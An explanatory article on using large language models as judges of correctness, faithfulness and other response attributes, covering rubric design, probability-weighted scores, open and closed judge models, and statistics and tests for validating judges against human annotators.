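# LLM judges of correctness, hallucination and other response attributes: reliability, closed and open models, and contamination

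## What is an LLM judge, and what does it mean to score one attribute of a response?

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted or trained to score, label or compare the outputs of another system, usually another language model. A short script can check a multiple-choice answer, but not whether a three-paragraph reply about a tenancy dispute is right, and people who can check that are slow and expensive. A judge model takes the reply and instructions in ordinary language and returns a grade, often within seconds. Users can have it grade something else by rewriting the instructions, without training a new model.

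An LLM judge can grade a reply as a whole or score a single attribute, which is one named property scored on its own, such as correctness, faithfulness or relevance. A rubric is a written description of what the attribute means and what each score level stands for. Scoring by attribute takes more work than asking for one overall mark, but it is useful because a reply can be good in one respect and bad in another.

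### One judgment from start to finish

Suppose a town council runs a chatbot that answers from a folder of leaflets. A resident asks when the library moved to Station Road. The software fetches a leaflet, and the chatbot replies, "The library moved to Station Road in 1987. It opens at nine on weekdays and lends garden tools as well as books." Both sentences come from the leaflet, but the leaflet misprints the year of the move, which was 1978. The council's evaluation team has recorded 1978 as its reference answer, which it treats as correct and shows to the judge for comparison.

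The team now wants three grades, so its evaluation program writes three prompts. *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models* (Chiang and Lee, 2023) divides such a rating prompt into four parts: a description of the task, the definition and criteria of the attribute, the text to rate, and a closing sentence that elicits the rating. The program then extracts the verdict from the judge's output.

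| Attribute | Rubric, in short | Shown besides the question and reply | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual correctness | No false specific claim and no conflict with the reference answer | Reference answer (1978) | Incorrect |
| Faithfulness | The source supports everything in the reply | The leaflet | Faithful |
| Relevance | From 1 (off the subject) to 5 (answers the question and adds nothing idle) | Nothing | 3 |

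None of these verdicts contradicts another. The year is wrong, the leaflet supports every word, and half of the reply concerns things the resident did not ask about. Together they tell the team that it should correct the leaflet and perhaps make the chatbot less talkative. An overall mark of 5 out of 10 would have told it neither. (Whether to call "1987" a hallucination depends on whether the word means a failure of factual correctness or a failure of faithfulness, a distinction that matters a good deal once judges have to detect it.)

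The verdict also depends on what the team puts in the prompt. If the team had supplied the reference answer instead of the leaflet as the source for faithfulness, the faithfulness verdict would have flipped even though the reply was the same. *PReMISE* (2026), a method for auditing rubrics, is based on the more general point that changing the rubric changes the measurement, even with the same judge model. It is safer to think of a judge as the model plus its rubric and materials than as the model alone.

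Real evaluations follow the same steps with more detailed rubrics. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, the main judge is GPT-5.4-mini, a small model from OpenAI. It receives the task, the reference solution and the candidate solution, always in that order, and is not told where the candidate solution came from. The main rubric assigns 90 of its 100 points to the steps of a German legal opinion: stating the issue, defining the legal term, applying it to the facts and concluding. The judge must respond in a fixed data format so that a program can read the scores.

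A judge sometimes returns no usable verdict or selects an option such as "cannot assess". *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) excludes such cases from its accuracy figures and compares two judges only on items that both scored. Without this restriction to shared items, a judge could look better by abstaining on the hard ones.

### One response or two, with or without a reference, on which scale

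Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Generation to Judgment*, a survey of the field, write the whole operation as

R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ)

where J is the judge, C₁ to Cₙ are the candidate responses and R is the result. When n is 1, the judge scores a single response, which the literature calls pointwise judging. When n is 2 the judging is pairwise, and above that it is listwise. The result R can be a score for each candidate, a ranking, or a selection of the best.

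In pairwise judging, the number of comparisons grows quickly, from 15 pairs for six systems to 190 for twenty. Judges also tend to favour the first answer, so careful users run every pair twice with the order swapped. Pointwise scoring needs only one judgment per response, but Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) warned in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that it may miss small differences between two answers, and that absolute scores are likely to shift when the judge model changes. In their tests, GPT-4 agreed with human experts in about 85% of cases with either format, leaving out ties. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) later found in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* that the better format depends on the judge. GPT-4o did somewhat better when it compared two answers, while smaller models often did better scoring one at a time.

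A preference between two answers doesn't show whether either one is correct, because a judge can still pick a winner when both are false. A team that wants to know how often its chatbot gets things wrong needs pointwise scores.

Grading with a reference answer changes the judge's task from solving the problem to comparing two texts. Zheng and colleagues tested this on ten mathematics questions, presenting the candidate answers in both orders. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 judgments. The count fell to 6 when the prompt told it to work out its own solution first, and to 3 when it received a reference solution. The failures had little to do with GPT-4's ability to do the arithmetic. When asked directly for the total price of some books, it gave the right figure, $280, but when judging a wrong answer of $295, it made arithmetic errors that led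 to $295. GPT-4 had generated the reference solutions itself before seeing the candidates' answers, so the gain came from solving the problems without the wrong answers in view, not from outside knowledge.

Twenty judgments by a 2023 model are weak evidence of the size of the effect today, but the same effect appeared that year on a broader set of tasks. *FLASK* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2023) found that removing the reference answer lowered GPT-4's correlation with human scores from 0.68 to 0.52, a larger drop than from removing the rubric or the written rationale. Evaluators still supply references in 2026 when they can get them, as *BenGER* illustrates. When no one has written a reference, or the question has many good answers, the judge must rely on the rubric and its own knowledge.

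The last choice is the scale, which can be binary (met or not met) or graded (ordered levels, commonly 1 to 5). Binary verdicts are easy to count, but they don't show how badly a response fails. A response with one wrong date among twenty correct facts gets the same failing verdict on correctness as one that is wrong throughout. Graded scales show the difference, but someone has to define the boundaries between levels, such as between a 3 and a 4. Rao and Callison-Burch tested judges on seven datasets with graded criteria, and on six of them every conventional LLM judge scored responses lower on average than the human raters did. They suggest that this could happen if the raters followed conventions that weren't in the rubric.

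A rubric often has several criteria. Some judges score each criterion in a separate request, while others read the whole rubric at once and return a verdict on each criterion. Much of the literature recommends separate requests, because the judge's impression of one criterion could affect its verdict on the next.

### The probability-weighted score

A language model produces text in small units called tokens, and before each one it computes a probability for every token that could come next. When the next token is the score, these probabilities include one for each possible score. The usual procedure keeps only the most likely score, such as "4", and discards the probabilities.

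Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, saw two drawbacks in that. On some tasks one digit dominates, such as 3 on a scale of 1 to 5, so that the scores hardly vary. And models tend to give whole numbers even when the prompt requests decimals, which leaves many responses tied. Their remedy was to multiply each possible score by its probability and add up the results:

score = Σ p(sᵢ) × sᵢ

If the judge puts probability 0.1 on a score of 3, 0.6 on 4 and 0.3 on 5, the result is 0.1 × 3 + 0.6 × 4 + 0.3 × 5 = 4.2. A second response with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 on the same scores gets 3.8. Both would get a 4 under the usual procedure.

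The probabilities have to add up to 1 for this to work, but the model may give some probability to tokens that are not scores. Suppose the three levels get 0.08, 0.48 and 0.24, and other words get the remaining 0.2. The raw sum would be 3.36, which is too low only because of the 0.2 on other words. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook, corrects this by dividing each probability by the total over the permitted scores, which brings the result back to 4.2. It then divides by the top score to get 0.84. The lowest possible score on this final scale is 0.2, although the handbook describes it as running from 0 to 1.

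The method needs the probabilities, which providers do not always release. OpenAI did not release them for GPT-4 in 2023, so Liu and colleagues sampled twenty answers per item and used the frequency of each score instead. Two 3s, twelve 4s and six 5s again average 4.2, but this approach needs twenty times as many outputs.

In the original experiments, the weighting raised the average rank correlation with human ratings of news summaries from 0.35 to 0.40 for GPT-3.5, but only from 0.50 to 0.51 for GPT-4. In a wider comparison using four judge models from 2024, Wang and colleagues measured how often each method picked the response that people preferred. The weighted mean beat the single most likely score in 92 of 120 cases.

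Wang and colleagues also found that the gain shrinks when the judge writes out its reasoning first. After GPT-4o wrote an explanation, its probabilities were largely concentrated around one score. Their spread on one benchmark fell from 0.103 to 0.039 of the scale, and the mean and the most likely score were nearly the same. Smaller judges that scored one response at a time were usually more accurate without an explanation. A 2023 result from Chiang and Lee looks like the opposite, because ChatGPT's ratings were closer to human ratings when the prompt also asked for an explanation. The two results may be compatible. Chiang and Lee averaged twenty outputs, each with its own explanation, whereas Wang and colleagues measured the probabilities after a single explanation. Averaging over many explanations preserves a spread of scores that a single explanation removes.

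*Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), a study of models that turn harmful after narrow training, still uses the weighted score, on a scale of 0 to 100. If the judge assigns 60% probability to "30" and 40% to "40", the score is 34. A newer class of judge, which Rao and Callison-Burch call decision models, returns only a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. In one mode, these models compute the same weighted mean and then round it to the nearest level, so 4.2 becomes 4.

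A weighted mean can mislead when the judge's probability is split between distant scores. Equal probabilities on 1 and 5 give a mean of 3, the same as putting all the probability on 3. For an attribute like correctness, where a response is often either right or wrong, the probabilities themselves are worth checking.

### From word overlap to separate attributes

Before LLM judges, automatic grading of free text mostly meant counting the words an output shared with a reference text. BLEU (2002, for translations) and ROUGE (2004, for summaries) both measure this overlap, which can be higher for a false answer than for a true one. In the library example, the reference is "The library moved to Station Road in 1978". The same sentence with the false date 1987 matches seven of the eight words, while the true answer "It was 1978" matches only one.

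Liu and colleagues tested their GPT-4 judge on news summaries that people had rated separately for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Averaged over the four attributes, the judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the human ratings, compared with 0.17 for a common version of ROUGE and 0.47 for UniEval, an evaluator that researchers had trained for the purpose. So accuracy was only part of the appeal of LLM judges in 2023. People could also have them score a new attribute by writing a new paragraph of instructions, without training another evaluator.

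Researchers still use the older metrics. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,334 papers on text generation from 2020 to 2025. The share that used LLM judges rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025, but about 95% of the papers used automatic metrics, with BLEU and ROUGE still prominent among them. Only 16% of the 2025 papers reported checking an LLM judge against human evaluation.

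Scoring by attribute and giving a single overall score came into use at roughly the same time. *Is ChatGPT a Good NLG Evaluator?* (2023) prompted ChatGPT with separate instructions for attributes such as relevance, and Liu and colleagues gave each attribute its own prompt. Zheng and colleagues, whose MT-Bench of 80 two-turn questions became a standard test for chatbots, instead listed helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail in one prompt and asked for a single rating from 1 to 10. They named this as a limitation and suggested that later work separate the dimensions.

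Within weeks, Ye and colleagues had defined twelve skills, including factuality, logical correctness, completeness and conciseness, and had GPT-4 pick the three that mattered most for each of 1,740 test items. The judge then scored those three skills from 1 to 5, with a separate rubric for each. Its correlation with human scores was 0.68, up from 0.64 when it gave one overall score. That gain is modest, and the better argument for the method is probably that it shows users which skill a model lacks.

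*Prometheus* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2023) is a model trained specifically for judging, on 100,000 graded responses that GPT-4 had generated. It lets users write their own rubric. The model takes an instruction, a response, the user's rubric and a reference answer that would earn full marks, and returns written feedback followed by a score from 1 to 5.

### Closed, open-weight and fully open models

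Kim and colleagues built Prometheus to avoid relying on GPT-4. They objected that GPT-4's workings were secret, that its provider could change it at any time, and that it was expensive to run at scale. Whether such objections apply to another model depends on exactly what its developer has released, and the word "open" is too broad to specify that.

The provider of a closed judge offers it only as a service and does not disclose its weights or training data. The weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine the model's output. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight judge, though its training data may still be secret. Fully open models, such as the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models, come with their training data as well.

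Kim and colleagues call Prometheus "fully open-source" and released their code, their training examples and the finished model. By the definitions above, however, it is an open-weight model, because they built it by further training Llama-2-Chat, and Meta has never published that model's original training data. The same caution applies to newer judges such as Decider, a decision model from the company Perplexity. Its weights are public and Perplexity discloses the data it used to train Decider, but it started from Qwen3.8-27B, and the disclosure does not cover that base model's earlier training data.

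A research group that has a judge's weights can keep using one fixed version and read its score probabilities directly. The group still can't tell from the weights whether the training data included the test questions or the human ratings of the answers. To find out, it would have to search the data from every stage of training, which is possible only with a fully open model.

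## How is a judge checked against human annotators, and which annotators count?

Even with access to a judge's weights, an evaluation team needs a validation set to find out whether the judge's verdicts are right. A validation set is a sample of items that people have labelled using the judge's rubric. The team runs the judge on those items and compares its verdicts with the human labels. The result depends on which statistic the team computes and who labelled the items.

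### Agreement, chance and the direction of errors

Raw agreement is the share of items on which the judge and the humans give the same label. It can mislead when one label is much more common than the other. If the humans label 95 of 100 answers correct, a judge that labels every answer correct agrees with them 95% of the time but finds none of the five errors.

Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

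κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the raw agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance if both raters assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, which is the score of the judge that passes everything.

As an illustration, suppose that people have called 134 of 300 answers hallucinated and the other 166 sound, and that two judges label the same answers. (The arithmetic is the same whether the word means a factual error or an unfaithful statement.)

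| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated answers flagged | 113 | 133 |
| Hallucinated answers missed | 21 | 1 |
| Sound answers passed | 151 | 56 |
| Sound answers flagged (false alarms) | 15 | 110 |
| Raw agreement | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| Chance agreement | 0.508 | 0.467 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.756 | 0.306 |

Judge A agrees with the humans on 113 + 151 = 264 of the 300 answers, or 0.88. It flags 128 answers and the humans flag 134, so by chance both would flag the same answer with probability 128/300 × 134/300 = 0.191 and both would pass it with probability 172/300 × 166/300 = 0.317. Chance agreement is therefore 0.508, and kappa is (0.88 − 0.508) / (1 − 0.508) = 0.756. Judge B flags 243 answers. The same steps give a chance agreement of 0.467 and a kappa of (0.63 − 0.467) / (1 − 0.467) = 0.306.

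Judge A has a much higher kappa than Judge B, but kappa doesn't show which way each judge errs. Judge A's errors nearly cancel out, so it puts the hallucination rate at 43%, close to the humans' 45%. Judge B puts it at 81%, and a team that wants to know how often its chatbot hallucinates can't use that figure as it stands. But if a person rereads every flagged answer, Judge B may be the better choice, because it misses only one faulty answer. Reporting both sensitivity, the share of faulty answers flagged (0.84 for A, 0.99 for B), and specificity, the share of sound answers passed (0.91 and 0.34), shows this difference. Formulas that correct for a judge's errors also use these two rates.

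Unlike raw agreement, kappa can be very low even when raters hardly ever disagree. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026), three senior law students checked whether AI-written assessments of human rights cases contained four required steps of legal reasoning. The students agreed 97% of the time, but a version of kappa for several raters was only 0.14. Nearly every assessment contained nearly every step, so the agreement expected by chance was already about 96%, and kappa measures only agreement beyond chance. In a case like this, neither number is much use without the other.

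On a graded scale, plain kappa treats a 4 in place of a 5 as no better than a 1 in place of a 5. Weighted kappa gives larger penalties to larger gaps:

κw = 1 − Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ / Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ

O is the share of items that the human scores i and the judge scores j, E is the share expected by chance, and w is the penalty, often (i − j)². Many papers use correlation instead, either Pearson's, which measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, or Spearman's, which compares only their order.

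These statistics can differ widely on the same scores. Suppose people score four answers 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a judge scores them 1, 2, 3 and 4. Raw agreement is zero and plain kappa is −0.23, but weighted kappa with squared penalties is 0.71 and both correlations are 1. The judge scores every answer one point too low, a consistent bias called severity. The bias is harmless if the team only wants to rank the answers, but matters a great deal if answers need a 4 to pass. The average signed difference, here −1, shows the bias directly.

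Rank correlation also has a problem with ties. *Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) points out that if a judge gives 100 items scores from 1 to 5, at least 20 of them must share a score, and that the scale wasn't designed to rank items against one another. The paper also objects to the common use of Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that works for any number of raters and for ordered scales. Alpha assumes that the raters are interchangeable and that their mistakes are mostly random, but a judge model's mistakes tend to be systematic, and alpha can't distinguish consistent errors from consistently correct scores.

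### How close could any judge come?

A judge's correlation of 0.6 with human ratings would be poor if people agreed with one another at 0.95, but respectable if they agreed at 0.6. Researchers therefore compare the judge with a "human ceiling", a term they use for two different quantities.

One is the agreement of a single annotator with the rest of the panel. It describes a typical person, so a good judge can exceed it. The other is the highest correlation that any judge could reach, given the noise in the human ratings. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, computes it from R₁, the correlation between two single raters of the same items. The reliability of the average of k raters is

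Rₖ = kR₁ / (1 + (k − 1)R₁)

and the ceiling is the square root of Rₖ. Narayanan applied this to SummEval, the set of 1,600 machine-written news summaries on which Liu and colleagues had tested G-EVAL. For the coherence ratings of its three experts, R₁ is 0.559. The reliability of their average is 0.79, and the ceiling is 0.89. A single expert correlates at 0.72 with the rest of the panel, and the judge in the study, the open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B, reached 0.57. So the judge had room to improve whichever ceiling one uses.

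JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets with more than 70,000 human-labelled items, gives an idea of how much the distance from the ceiling varies. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) ran 11 models on it, usually with the instructions given to the human annotators. GPT-4o did best overall, with an average kappa of 0.28 on datasets with categories and an average Spearman correlation of 0.50 on those with graded scores.

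GPT-4o's agreement with human annotators varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. Its kappa was 0.84 on ordinary instruction-following items and 0.58 on items built to fool the judge. On the faithfulness of news summaries it was 0.72, close to the human figure of 0.74. On a set of chatbot conversations it was only 0.05, compared with 0.58 for people. On recipes, GPT-4o's correlation with the pooled human ratings was 0.78, above the 0.65 of an individual rater. How hard people found a task doesn't fully explain the gaps between judges and people.

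Results also varied by attribute. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 did best on acceptability and verbosity, two open-weight Mixtral models did best on coherence and consistency, and every model did badly at rating how engaging a text was. Agreement was especially low for toxicity and safety, and on some safety datasets it was negative. This was partly because models refused to answer or gave explanations instead of labels, and Bavaresco and colleagues replaced those responses with random labels. The models also agreed with people more about human-written text than about machine-written text, which is what most LLM judges are used to grade.

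These results are for 2024 models, so the individual figures are out of date, but the variation between tasks persists. A November 2026 test of 18 models, described below, again found datasets on which every judge was an acceptable substitute for a person and others on which none was.

### Items on which people disagree

An average over a validation set mixes easy items, where all the annotators agree, with contested ones. Elangovan and colleagues separated the two. In one of their datasets, five people had labelled each pair of sentences according to whether one followed from the other. Over all pairs, Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from early 2024, seemed to be as good a judge as a person, since its alpha with the human majority was 0.72 and the annotators' alpha among themselves was 0.70.

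On the 58% of pairs where all five people agreed, though, the judge's alpha was only 0.83, against 1.00 for the humans. This was offset by the most contested 16%, where the judge's alpha was 0.37 and the humans' was 0.04. Elangovan and colleagues showed with simulated data that even random labels can benefit from disagreement among people. If two people disagree about an item, a third label chosen at random matches either one of them or neither, so it agrees with them at least as well as they agree with each other. A validation set with many contested items can therefore make a poor judge appear to agree with people as well as they agree with each other.

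Their remedy was to report agreement separately for items with high and low human consensus. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, argue that the comparison is still unfair. Researchers usually compare the judge with a pooled label, such as the median of six ratings, but compare human annotators with one another individually. Pooling removes noise, which makes the pooled label easier to match than one person's rating.

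He and colleagues tested how much this matters on three software engineering benchmarks. In one, six people had rated how well 400 commit messages (programmers' short notes on a code change) explained the reason for the change. On the contested half of the messages, GPT-4 agreed with the pooled label at an alpha of 0.63, while the humans agreed with one another at only 0.40. But when He and colleagues compared each person's ratings with the median of the other five, human agreement rose to 0.57, and the remaining gap was too small to distinguish from noise.

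A fair target doesn't remove every distortion. Items count as contested because these particular humans disagreed on them, so selecting those items lowers the humans' agreement but not the judge's. On contested summaries of computer code, GPT-4-turbo still led the humans by 0.43 on content adequacy after He and colleagues had matched the targets. They then held out one of the three raters, selected the summaries on which the other two disagreed, and scored the held-out rater as if that rater were the judge. The held-out rater led by 0.48 on summaries of Java code and 0.39 on Python, while GPT-4-turbo, scored in the same way, led by only 0.26 and 0.30. Since a human can also achieve such a lead, it is not evidence of superhuman judgment.

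Over all items, the best judges from the original studies scored below the held-out humans on every benchmark, though on code readability the gap was within the noise. Switching to a frontier model (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 4.8) brought no consistent improvement. On the reasons given in commit messages, these three scored 0.60 to 0.64, below the older GPT-4's 0.75. The original researchers had chosen GPT-4 and its prompt because they did best on these same items, while the newer models used a prompt written for older models, so the result doesn't show that the newer models are worse judges in general. Still, a team can't assume that a stronger model will agree more closely with its annotators.

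For teams that need a single number, He and colleagues propose a score that gives more weight to items on which people agree:

HCA = Σ wᵢ(Rᵢ − Jᵢ) / Σ wᵢ(Rᵢ − Hᵢ), with wᵢ = max(0, Rᵢ − Hᵢ)

HCA stands for human-ceiling agreement. For each item, J is the average distance between the judge's rating and the human ratings, H is the average distance between two humans, and R is the expected distance for a random scorer. The item's weight is R minus H, with a minimum of 0. If three people all give an item a 5 on a scale where all five scores are equally common, H is 0 and R is 2, so the weight is 2. If they give 1, 3 and 5, they differ by more than random scores would, so the weight is 0 and the item drops out. A judge that does no better than random gets an HCA of 0, and one as close to the individual raters as they are to each other gets 1. On the reasons in commit messages, GPT-4 scored 0.87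 and the three frontier models scored between 0.75 and 0.80.

### The alternative annotator test

None of these statistics has an agreed pass mark, such as a kappa of 0.6. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) instead proposes a yes-or-no test of whether the judge represents a group of annotators about as well as a member of the group does. The test needs at least three annotators and a random sample of items, each labelled by several of them. It works as follows.

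1. Set one annotator aside. For each item, compute how well the judge matches the remaining annotators, and how well the annotator who was set aside matches them. With categories, the measure is the share of the others who gave the same label. With graded scores, it is the size of the error.
2. Compute ρf, the share of items on which the judge matches the others at least as well as the annotator does, and ρh, the share on which the annotator matches them at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both.
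3. Choose an allowance, ε, for the fact that a judge is cheaper than a person. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowdworkers.
4. Test the null hypothesis that ρf ≤ ρh − ε, using a paired t-test. Rejecting it counts as a win for the judge over that annotator.
5. Repeat for every annotator, and correct for the number of tests so that on average at most 5% of the wins are false.
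6. Accept the judge if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

The t-test needs at least 30 items. With an allowance of 0.2, 50 to 100 items were enough in most of the experiments, and a stricter allowance of 0.1 typically needed about twice as many.

The size of the allowance can decide whether the judge wins. Suppose that on 100 items the judge and an annotator match the others equally well 70 times, the judge does better 14 times and the annotator does better 16 times. Then ρf is 0.84 and ρh is 0.86, so the judge is slightly worse. With an expert's allowance of 0.2, the test statistic is (0.02 − 0.2) / 0.055 = −3.3, and the judge wins comfortably. With a crowdworker's allowance of 0.1, it is −1.5, and the judge doesn't win. Passing the test therefore means that the judge is good enough given its price, and a team should choose the allowance before it sees the results.

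Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024 on ten datasets. The two smaller open-weight models could not process images, so the two tasks with images used only the other four. The results below are for a plain prompt.

| Dataset | Task | Annotators | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAX | Name the relation between two words | 8 crowdworkers | 2 of 6 |
| LGBTeen | Assess emotional support from chatbots | 4 experts | 2 of 6 |
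| MT-Bench | Compare two chatbot conversations | 3 experts | 0 of 6 |
| Framing | Answer questions on climate articles | 4 trained workers | 5 of 6 |
| CEBaB-A | Judge the sentiment of restaurant reviews by aspect | 10 crowdworkers | 5 of 6 |
| SummEval | Rate summaries on four attributes | 3 experts | 0 of 6 |
| 10k Prompts | Rate the quality of prompts | 13 trained workers | 2 of 6 |
| CEBaB-S | Infer star ratings from reviews | 10 crowdworkers | 6 of 6 |
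| Lesion | Score features of skin lesions in images | 6 trained workers | 2 of 4 |
| KiloGram | Describe abstract shapes | 50 crowdworkers | 1 of 4 |

The judges passed in 25 of 56 cases. They did well at identifying sentiment but failed on the two datasets that most resemble everyday LLM judging, MT-Bench, which compares chatbots, and SummEval, which rates summaries. When four worked examples were added to the prompt, two models passed on SummEval. No model passed on MT-Bench with any prompt.

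A weak judge can also pass the test by giving high scores when most of the human scores are high. On SummEval, the experts gave 89% of the summaries a 5 for consistency, meaning faithfulness to the article. Most models gave a 5 only about 30% of the time and failed. Mistral 7B, the weakest judge on SummEval by correlation, gave high scores almost as often as the experts and passed on consistency. Calderon and colleagues offer a version of the test that gives rare labels more weight. They also warn that a researcher could make a judge pass by comparing it with careless annotators, and ask users to publish the agreement among the humans along with the result.

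The test requires the same annotators to label many items, but large projects often use many people who label a few each. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), a successor from partly the same team, removes this requirement. The procedure repeatedly draws a random sample of items with three human labels each, replaces one label per item with the judge's, and checks whether alpha falls. By default, the judge passes if it is statistically clear that disagreement, defined as 1 minus alpha, grows by less than 10%. For example, if the humans' alpha is 0.60, alpha with the judge's labels included has to stay above 0.56.

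Omar and colleagues also found that about 100 items were often enough. They ran 18 models, including GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With one standard prompt, judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 35%. Counting each judge's best prompt raised the share to 47%, but this gives every judge several attempts at the same test. All the judges passed on restaurant reviews, and none passed on a dataset about loneliness where the human annotators' alpha was 0.90.

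Omar and colleagues could check the test itself on one image dataset whose correct labels were known independently. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average annotator passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence that the test works when annotators are mostly right, as they were here, averaging 94% accuracy. The test becomes meaningless when human agreement is close to zero. In simulations, even random labels began to pass once alpha fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues advise using the test only where alpha is at least 0.2.

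### Reliable annotators can measure different things

A judge that passes such a test can replace a member of that particular panel. But agreement among the panel's members shows only that their scores are consistent (reliability), not that the scores capture the attribute the team cares about (validity). A bathroom scale that always reads three kilos too heavy is reliable but not valid, and comparing it with identical scales wouldn't reveal the error.

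SummEval allows an unusually direct comparison of experts and crowdworkers as annotators, because three experts and five crowdworkers rated the same summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, with the same instructions. Narayanan found that Qwen2.5-32B's scores had a correlation of 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' average, depending on the attribute, but only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers' average.

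The crowdworkers' ratings were far from random, so carelessness does not explain why the judge's scores failed to match them. Each crowdworker's scores correlated at 0.61 to 0.63 with the average of the other four. On coherence, the reliability of the panel average was 0.83 for the crowdworkers and 0.79 for the experts. A weak judge does not explain the mismatch either, because the experts' average predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge did. Narayanan also ran smaller versions of the model, down to one sixty-fourth of the size. From the smallest to the largest, the average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while the correlation with the crowdworkers stayed near zero at every size.

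The summaries came from 16 systems, each of which had summarised the same 100 articles. Differences between systems accounted for 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' ratings, but only about 1% of the variation in the crowdworkers' ratings, no more than chance would produce. The crowdworkers' scores depended on the article instead, and all 16 summaries of the same article tended to get similar scores. The crowdworkers may have been rating something real about the articles, but their ratings don't help compare systems, which is the benchmark's purpose.

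Narayanan doesn't claim that the experts were right, and the study can't show why the panels diverged. The experts rated in two rounds and saw each other's first scores before the second, whereas the crowdworkers rated once, alone. SummEval reports that the experts' alpha rose from 0.41 to 0.71 between the rounds, and that the crowdworkers' was 0.49. A team choosing the more reliable panel after the first round would therefore have chosen the crowdworkers. The study covers one dataset and one family of judge models, partly because few datasets publish separate ratings from two groups on the same items. Even so, it shows that a result such as "agrees with humans at 0.55" is incomplete unless the annotators are identified.

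Bavaresco and colleagues had found what looks like the opposite, with models agreeing better with non-experts than with experts on graded scales. They suggest that non-experts, like models, may rely on surface features of a text. But their comparison is largely between different datasets, so the tasks differed along with the annotators. Narayanan compared annotators on the same summaries, which is cleaner but covers only one task. There is no general rule yet about which kind of annotator a judge will resemble.

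Agreement among several LLM judges doesn't show that they agree with people. In the study of human rights cases, Raina and colleagues asked the three law students to rate how comprehensive each step of GPT-5.4's reasoning was, compared with the court's own judgment. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro rated the same texts. Agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.41 among the judges and 0.09 among the students, but the judges' correlations with the students' average were only 0.16, 0.24 and 0.33. Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges are reliable but not valid, since they agree on a pattern that people don't share.

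The study has only 22 cases, and its results can also be read more mildly. If 0.09 is roughly the reliability of one student, the formula above gives a reliability of 0.23 for the average of three, and a ceiling of about 0.48. GPT-5.5's 0.33 looks less weak against that ceiling than against 1. The students' scores clustered at the top of the scale and fell within one point of each other 87% of the time, which left little variation for any judge to predict. On conciseness, the judges agreed with one another no better than the students did, with alphas of 0.08 and 0.11. It is safer to conclude that agreement among three models is weak evidence that they are right, and that this panel was too noisy to show how wrong the models were.

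Sometimes annotators disagree because more than one rating is defensible. In the library example, one person may find the sentence about garden tools irrelevant, another may find it helpful, and a careful person may think either label is acceptable. Most rating forms force a choice. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) model the recorded label as depending on which options the person considers reasonable, any slips of attention, and how the person chooses when several options seem reasonable. People and judge models may choose differently among reasonable options. A judge can then appear to disagree with people who would have accepted its answer, or match their forced choices while differing about what is acceptable.

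Guerdan and colleagues tested the consequences by having five commercial models judge the toxicity of online comments. The judge that agreed best with a single pooled label, the usual criterion, performed up to 34% worse than the judge they selected after allowing for multiple defensible ratings. They propose letting raters mark every option they find reasonable instead. On a yes-or-no question, a team can get the same information by adding "maybe" and telling raters to use it whenever both answers are defensible.

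## How well do judges decide whether an answer is correct?

A judge that has a reference answer can assess correctness by comparing two texts. If it has no reference, it must recall or work out the right answer itself. In the library example, it would have to guess unless the date of the move was in its training data.

### Comparing an answer with a reference

*Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) used a task on which people rarely disagree. Nine models answered 400 questions from TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions with short reference answers. Three people graded 1,200 of these answers and on average matched their majority vote 98.5% of the time. Ambiguity in the task could therefore explain very little of any large difference between a judge and the human graders.

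Eleven language models then graded the answers. The study measured agreement between graders using Scott's pi, a relative of Cohen's kappa that assumes both raters use each label at the same rate as each other. The human graders averaged 0.96. The three best judges, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama-3 70B and Llama-3.1 70B, reached 0.87 or 0.88, but the total score they gave a model could still differ from the human score by up to 5 percentage points. Ranking the nine models was much easier. A simple script that checked whether the answer contained the reference had a pi of only 0.64, but its ranking correlated with the human ranking at 0.99.

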